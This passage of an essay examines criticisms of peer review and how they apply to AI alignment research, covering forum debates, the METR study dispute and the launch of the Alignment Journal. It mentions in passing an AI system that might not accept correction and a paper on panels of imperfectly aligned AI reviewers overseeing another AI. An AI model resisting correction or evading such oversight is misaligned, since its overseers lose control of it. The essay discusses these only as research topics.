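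When Mastroianni reposted the essay in early 2025, a reader used the vaccine paper to argue that publication is a weak-link problem even if funding research is a strong-link one. A reply on Experimental History, apparently Mastroianni's, separates science, which is understanding the world, from science communication, which is "making sure that everyone believes the right things". It accepts that communication is a weak-link problem. But as the reader pointed out, a journal does both jobs with the same paper. The distinction also weakens the beef argument, which is about what outsiders believe, because if communication is a weak-link problem, the obvious remedy is to replace Gary with a better inspector.

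### Timid authors and unreadable papers

Mastroianni thinks the worst effect of review is on how authors think. He writes that scientists who need reviewers' approval to keep their jobs learn not to have strange ideas, much as a teenager learns not to do anything uncool. Reviewers can also push authors towards dishonesty, because an author who can impress a reviewer only with a successful second experiment has a strong reason to make it work.

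For support, Mastroianni mainly quotes Nobel laureates who say that nobody could build a career like theirs today. Peter Higgs, for example, said he would not be considered productive enough to get an academic job. But the five statements Mastroianni quotes are about jobs, grants and university places, not journal reviewers. Scientists with more secure jobs might write bolder papers even if every journal kept its reviewers.

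Some support for the complaint comes from computer science, where conferences decide what counts. In Computational Complexity's *Peer Review* (2023), a computer scientist says that committees often play safe, and that their decisions are so random that researchers do better by submitting many small papers than by working on one strong result. Bolder reviewers wouldn't remove the incentive to submit many small papers, because it comes from random decisions combined with counting papers.

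As for style, Mastroianni says authors now have to write papers "like a legal contract". Elton answers that jokes and fine phrases can make writing less precise, and that most of the changes reviewers have asked him for made his papers clearer. A biology editor, commenting on another scientist's blog, noted that reviewers and editors often repair the English of authors who learned it as a second language. Native speakers rarely notice this benefit, which matters most to readers who also learned English as a second language.

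### Finding papers without journals

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne wrote that post, *A scientist says that peer review is obsolete* (2022), on Why Evolution Is True three days after the essay appeared. He agreed that reviews are often hasty and miss errors, but complained that Mastroianni offered no replacement. Coyne wanted some quality control to spare readers from wading through papers by "loons and creationists", and asked how anyone would find good papers scattered across the internet. He added that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson partly agreed with Mastroianni but had argued on Facebook that review with a chance to appeal does improve papers.

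Mastroianni answered similar worries in *The dance of the naked emperors*. If the Nobel committee let everyone print a prize certificate at home, he wrote, nobody would print thousands, because they would be worthless. Authors now produce so many papers because publishing in a journal earns them credit that uploading a PDF does not. Creationists already have their own peer-reviewed journal, and he thinks they remain a minority because their arguments are worse. He told people whom reviewers had helped that so much reviewing ought to help somebody, and that comments are better when people write them out of interest instead of obligation.

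The certificate analogy works only if employers don't start counting something else. The computer scientist at Computational Complexity would like everyone to post papers online, but thinks review survives mostly because universities and funders need some way to compare people. Without review, they might count citations or downloads, and authors would chase those. *Gatekeeping should be conserved in the open science era* (2024), an article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, also objects to citation counts and search rankings, because it expects both to bring back the old advantages of status.

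Robert de Vries, a sociologist at the University of Kent, agreed with Mastroianni that peer review "sucks" but worried that losing it would hurt discoverability, the chance that suitable readers come across a paper they were not already looking for. In *Yes, peer review sucks. But attention-economy hellscapes would be worse*, de Vries (2023) recalls that his first paper took over a year to get into a journal and then gathered a steady trickle of citations. He had no website and avoided social media, so he thinks hardly anyone would have seen the paper if he had only posted it as a PDF.

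His solution is to replace journals with many small forums, each devoted to one topic or even one hypothesis. Readers would rate and comment on papers in public, and the best-rated papers would move up to more general forums. Every new paper would also go to one or two randomly chosen members, who would have to respond, even if only with a thumbs up, or lose the right to post. If each paper needs two such responses, a member who posts two papers a year would owe only four responses a year.

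De Vries's compulsory votes would fix a weakness in Wei Dai's case for forums, which is that nobody on a forum has to read anything. But they would give authors less than a journal does, because authors can't learn from a thumbs up what is wrong with their paper. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that one or two random votes are also a noisy way to decide what gets noticed. The votes could get an obscure paper its first readers, but it would still depend on volunteers for detailed criticism.

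Elton makes a similar case on behalf of new researchers. Peer review gets at least two experts to read an unknown author's work, and double-blind review makes them judge it on its merits. Calvin McCarter, whom Elton quotes, argued in a comment on Mastroianni's essay that double-blind review suits a strong-link problem because it finds more of the good papers, even though it also lets through more bad ones.

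Mastroianni's best evidence that authors can manage without journals is his own experience. *Things could be better* (Mastroianni and Ludwin-Peery, 2022) reports that when people imagine how things could be different, they usually imagine them being better. The two psychologists wrote the paper in plain language, with jokes and an admission that they had forgotten why they ran one of the studies, and posted it online with all their data. Thousands of people read it, and Mastroianni says he got more useful criticism on it than on anything else he has published.

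Elton judged that only 5 to 10% of the more than 100 comments on the paper contained criticism or useful scientific feedback. That is still at least five comments, more than the two or three reports a journal usually provides, though a comment is normally much shorter than a report. Other researchers have also repeated the work, which few reviewers attempt. Learning Joy's *2nd Replication of Things Could Be Better* describes the second attempt, run by a psychology doctoral student.

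Elton's stronger objection is that the subject has mass appeal, and a paper on a new quantum material would struggle to attract as many readers. He had also attributed the paper's success to Mastroianni's existing audience. Mastroianni corrected him, saying it took off overnight after a link was posted by an automatic Twitter account that announced every new paper on the preprint server PsyArXiv. But if the account announced every paper, it can't explain why this one did so well. Mastroianni also told Elton that going viral isn't the point, and that scientists should reach people who can build on their work by getting to know others in their field. This advice is sensible but hardest to follow for the unknown authors Elton is worried about.

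The philosophers Heesen and Bright have a more detailed plan than Mastroianni's. Authors would publish on a preprint server whenever they felt ready and revise in response to comments, while journals would review papers that were already public and collect the best. Other scientists could build on a result months earlier, and readers would still have journals to guide them. Parts of mathematics and physics already work much like this and continue to function. Heesen and Bright conclude that abolishing review before publication is the better choice on present evidence, because every effect they examined was good or neutral. But they count an effect as neutral when there is too little evidence to judge it, including the effect on unknown authors' chances of finding readers.

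## Forum or journal for alignment research, 2023 to 2026

In January 2023, a month after Mastroianni's essay appeared, a member of the LessWrong team wrote that many people in alignment wanted more of a review process. The team member hesitated to create anything official because researchers had not yet agreed on the field's basic concepts and would struggle to agree on standards. As a stopgap, the team member invited people in alignment to use LessWrong's annual review, in which readers assess and vote on posts from an earlier year. Readers had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021 for the review.

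One commenter asked what people thought of the claim that peer review causes much of what is wrong with science, and linked to Mastroianni's essay and four older articles. The commenter had recently seen the essay and admitted to then searching for articles saying that peer review doesn't work. Someone asked how peer review was supposed to cause these problems, but the commenter didn't feel qualified to say. This comment is the clearest direct use of the essay in the alignment debate, and it had little visible influence. Most participants argued from their own experience of forums and conferences, as Wei Dai had in 2017.

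Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, agreed that a lot of alignment work was confused or stated its conclusions without arguing for them. But he doubted that review would help, because reviewers would have to reason better than the authors and he didn't expect them to. Another commenter replied that reviewers only need to make different mistakes. If an author and a reviewer each miss 30% of errors independently, both will miss only 9%, but if they learned the subject from the same posts, the figure could stay close to 30%. Shah accepted the correction but still predicted that reviewers wouldn't catch the problems.

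Shah also expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing, when comments on the details would be more useful. He thought few forum commenters knew enough machine learning to judge those details. He gave authors feedback on papers privately, and guessed that public reviews would take ten times as much work because he would have to write for strangers and hold himself to a higher standard. A journal's confidential reports avoid most of that extra work.

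Another commenter wanted a journal that paid for careful reviews, rejected unsuitable papers within a week and returned first reviews within two weeks. Existing venues took about four months even when quick, and had few reviewers who knew alignment. The commenter doubted that researchers got enough criticism from friends and forum readers. Criticism from people with different assumptions is uncomfortable to receive and tiring to write, so authors ask for too little of it and readers offer too little. An opponent feared that a new journal would divide readers' attention, and preferred to pay for structured reviews on the Alignment Forum and rank posts by those reviews instead of votes.

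### Writing for academics

Two months later, David Krueger, a machine-learning academic who works on AI safety, wrote on LessWrong about several conversations in which he had urged safety researchers outside universities to publish at machine-learning conferences. They replied that this was a lot of work and that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Krueger answered that they were missing people they didn't know, some of whom had useful expertise, just as machine-learning researchers were becoming interested in safety. He suggested that funders should require work that academics could follow. He added, more cynically, that researchers who don't publish protect themselves from competition, because anyone interested in their area has to talk to them.

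Several commenters thought this suspicion was unfair, because anyone can read the Alignment Forum, and formatting a paper and dealing with reviewers is tedious enough to explain why people avoid it. But outsiders can still find posts hard to use. One commenter had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning, who said they had never heard of the author or that the argument had too little mathematics or code for them to judge. Another, who had moved from academia to mainstream machine-learning research, often found LessWrong posts harder to understand than academic papers.

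The strongest reply to Krueger came from an independent researcher who works on neuroscience and alignment. He accepted that some people should explain their work to academics, but said that academics in the field already did so all the time. He thought that for certain projects, the effort of getting into a conference could halve real progress or push researchers towards less useful questions. He had reached many neuroscientists without publishing peer-reviewed papers. Authors sometimes told him he might be the first person, apart from their collaborators and referees, to read their paper closely.

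A commenter who wrote for both journals and forums replied that this researcher was unusually good at seeking people out, and that most of the community would do better with a more conventional record. The commenter also warned that people on a forum can easily believe they are making progress when outside reviewers would quickly show that somebody had already done the work.

A former neuroscientist argued the opposite, that the Alignment Forum has all the virtues of peer review without the delay, and that everyone can learn from a forum discussion, whereas experts discuss journal articles privately. This describes posts that attract expert readers well, but as the replies to Dai had already pointed out, nobody has to read the other posts.

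Much of Krueger's argument is about writing clearly for outsiders, which doesn't require peer review. An arXiv preprint would reach many of the people he had in mind, if the moderators accepted it. The case for a reviewed venue therefore depends more on the criticism authors would receive and on whether outsiders would trust unreviewed work.

### Independent and paid reviewers

The philosopher David Thorstad made both criticisms of effective altruism in June 2023. Many of the movement's central writings appear on blogs and forums, or as reports from its own organisations. Thorstad objected that these venues are not independent, because they usually serve a single cause and favour the movement's existing views. Most reviewing happens after publication, and the commenters are rarely specialists and can't reject a piece or insist on changes. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned academic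 reviews of some reports before publishing them, but Thorstad had never heard of it abandoning a report because of bad reviews.

He was particularly concerned about the lack of anonymity. Open Philanthropy tended to tell authors who their reviewers were. A reviewer who wants to stay on good terms with the author and the foundation that is paying has a reason to soften criticism and add praise. If the review will be public, the reviewer also has to think about how committed effective altruists will react.

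Thorstad's evidence that peer review works is weaker than his account of what the movement lacks. He cites surveys in which academics approve of it, a study of economics journals by Card and DellaVigna, and a 2015 study by Li and Agha, who found that grant proposals with better review scores led to more publications and citations. None of this measures whether reviewers catch errors. He also notes that critics of peer review still publish almost entirely in reviewed journals, but they may do so because their jobs depend on it. It is easier to accept his claim that the movement's unreviewed work lacks credibility. He says that most scholars assume this work isn't worth reading and so don't read it, which makes them hard to persuade even if they are wrong.

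In May 2026 an EA Forum post, *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*, proposed hiring outside experts to check research plans as well as finished papers, because researchers can still fix a study's design before they have done the work. Its main example was a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has about a 50% chance of completing. The post complained that METR had guessed the human times for most of the longer tasks instead of measuring them, and had not made this clear until 2026.

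If the complaint is right, reviewers could plausibly have corrected this fault just by asking where the human times came from. In the medical study that Elton cites, papers improved most in how they discussed their limits. One person replied that it was unfair of the proposer to accuse METR, in the comments, of deliberately misleading people, and noted that the proposer had not published these objections in a peer-reviewed journal either.

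In another EA Forum discussion of METR's study, a critic of the study took a more moderate view of peer review. The critic, who had reviewed for computer-science conferences, said that peer review removes the most blatantly bad papers and that laypeople are safest relying on work that has passed it, but that "the real test of a study is the criticism it receives after its publication". The critic wanted other researchers to repeat METR's work with better methods but knew of nobody who had.

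The replies to the May proposal showed how difficult it is to buy good reviews. A mathematician doubted the ten-day review service that the proposal recommended, since journals usually gave her 60 to 90 days for a report and her last one had taken 10 to 15 hours. She then found that the service was unconnected to the academic publisher whose name appeared all over its website, and the proposer withdrew the recommendation. Another commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had not always acted on unenthusiastic reviews. One commenter remembered that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, had put a paper through a good philosophy journal, and that the process took a long time, hardly improved the paper and brought little prestige.

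The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate papers in public. It lets authors publish elsewhere and wants institutions to reward those who respond openly to criticism. This makes a negative review harder to ignore. The experts can stay anonymous, as Thorstad would want, but they cannot stop publication.

### Does Mastroianni's argument apply to alignment?

Mastroianni's figures for how often reviewers catch errors come from medicine and may not apply to a mistaken proof or to a definition that leaves out the dangerous case. Reviewers might catch a broken proof more easily than a statistical error, and a bad definition less easily, but nobody in these exchanges had measured either. Shah's doubts are about alignment research, but they are a prediction.

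Mastroianni's proposal for replacing journals applies more directly to alignment research. He wants scientists to post their work online in their own words, which alignment researchers had been doing for years. They published quickly and explored ideas that conferences would probably have refused, but many complained that careful criticism was scarce and that outsiders couldn't follow the work. These complaints came from people who chose to join arguments about publishing, so they don't show what most researchers thought.

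Forums have not removed the pressure to conform either. The Alignment Forum selects its members, and funders decide who can afford to do research. One LessWrong contributor complained that people gained status by doing research that fitted the current idea of good work and by agreeing with those who already had status. Forums do have an advantage over journals in that a researcher can publish an unusual idea without anyone's approval, though the researcher may still need approval to get a grant.

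Mastroianni's claim that bad papers do little harm is the least convincing part of his argument when applied to alignment research. The search for new alignment methods may well be a strong-link problem, since one method that works could matter more than a hundred that don't. But if an AI company deploys a system in reliance on a published proof that it will accept correction, and the proof contains a mistake, better papers elsewhere won't help. In the 2023 thread, the commenter who proposed a journal worried that urgency would lead researchers into logical mistakes that "end up being extremely costly".

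This is a reason to check important results carefully, but it doesn't show that a journal would check them well enough. If reviewers missed the mistake and the company trusted the paper more because it had passed review, the journal would have made things worse, like Gary's sticker on the beef in Mastroianni's essay. A journal for alignment therefore has to publish what its reviewers found as well as whether they approved.

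Forums were the dominant system in alignment, so a journal would add variety as long as funders and employers didn't start to require publication in it. Mastroianni's later objection to "scientific monoculture" is therefore not an argument against trying a journal.

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, which its founders announced in early 2026, combines peer review with several features of the forums. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, handle operations, and a board of eight senior editors controls scholarly decisions. The board includes Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the philosopher Seth Lazar, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of safe agents. The journal also has seven advisers, who have no role in accepting papers. One of them is Scott Aaronson, who had defended peer review that includes a chance to appeal. The journal's full editorial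 board hears appeals.

Authors must post a preprint under their own names before they submit to the Alignment Journal, so readers don't have to wait for the reviewers. This resembles Heesen and Bright's plan for journals to assess papers that are already public. Unlike The Unjournal, the Alignment Journal doesn't let authors publish the same paper in another journal or conference, though it may accept a substantially extended version of a conference paper.

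The editors pay reviewers. Under an example schedule that the founders published before the launch, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, twice that for an excellent report, and another $100 for each week the report came in before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600, or $40 to $60 an hour if it took the 10 to 15 hours that the mathematician spent on her last report. An excellent review of the same paper, finished two weeks early, would earn $1,200, and the reviewer could earn another $300 by writing a public summary of the paper.

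The founders had tried paying reviewers smaller amounts for the proceedings of a 2025 alignment conference, which cost about $850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to respond afterwards. The conference deadline may explain the early speed just as well as the payments do. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept payment, so the founders planned to let reviewers give the money to charity.

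The public summary, which the founders first called a "reviewer abstract", appears beside the authors' own abstract. It describes the paper's contribution, its weaknesses and the readers it suits. The founders instruct reviewers to describe a deficiency instead of calling the work weak, and to avoid an overall verdict. In one summary from the 2025 conference, the reviewer warned that a paper's theorems relied on strong assumptions and that the proofs might disappoint readers expecting new mathematics. In effect, this is a serious version of Mastroianni's warning label. Authors can ask for changes, and can withdraw the paper if they can't agree on the wording, which may tempt reviewers to soften the summary.

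The journal's policy on naming reviewers is a compromise between Dai's and Thorstad's views. Under the founders' published plan, reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper, but the journal names them by default if it accepts the paper. They can choose whether to sign the summary. Reviewers who recommend rejection are not named if the paper is rejected, which meets much of Thorstad's concern about retaliation, but a harsh reviewer of an accepted paper may be. The policy may also make reviewers too cautious, because they could be publicly embarrassed for approving a bad paper but not for rejecting a good one. The founders acknowledge that an anonymous reviewer could still unfairly sink a good paper, which is the worse mistake if Mastroianni is right that science is a strong-link problem.

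The *BMJ* experiment gives neither side much support, since asking reviewers to sign their reviews made no difference to how many errors they found. The orthopaedic trial gives better evidence for hiding authors' names, but the Alignment Journal can't hide them because anyone can look up the preprint.

Editors judge whether a paper's claims are correct, whether it adds to the understanding of intelligent systems, and whether it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Reviewers will probably disagree most about value, and Shah expected them to repeat old arguments about it. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that choosing the best papers will be harder than rejecting poor ones.

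The journal's scope is narrower than its name suggests. A paper should make a claim that would still matter if its particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. Editors turn away most benchmark papers, as well as capability tests that bring no theoretical advance, so they would probably desk-reject METR's study. They also don't plan to accept replications of experiments at first. When a commenter asked about very speculative philosophy, an organiser replied that a new technical journal could lose credibility by publishing work with less objective standards. The Alignment Forum remains the more natural place for early ideas of that kind.

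The founders also plan to use AI to find suitable reviewers, flag errors that can be checked and compare reviewers' comments with the paper. They would probably hold back any AI report until the human reviewers had submitted their own, so that it didn't steer them all towards the same faults. Authors and reviewers may use AI freely but remain responsible for what they write. Riedel expects editors to reject most low-quality submissions by hand at first, and doesn't know how soon they will need automated screening.

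The journal only partly meets Thorstad's demand for independence. Several editors and advisers work at universities, but others work for AI companies or alignment organisations. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is paying for the first year, with extra money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both support work on AI safety. That doesn't give the funders a say over individual papers, but a sceptical academic may still think the field is reviewing itself. The founders want to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, which would make reviewing more independent and help with blind spots that alignment researchers share.

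A journal can choose those reviewers one paper at a time because it has no annual deadline. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) moved to year-round submissions in October for a similar reason. Its editors explained that when a conference assigns every paper at once, it ends up with reviewers who are available but not necessarily expert.

The Alignment Journal's founders had hoped to take their first submissions as early as April 2026 and eventually to publish papers about a month after receiving them. They later decided to begin with invited authors and open to everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the opening in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October. The journal's home page then listed four papers under review and none published. One proves under what conditions a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even if no reviewer is fully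 aligned. Anyone could volunteer to review the papers, and the editors had found three of the nine human reviewers they needed.
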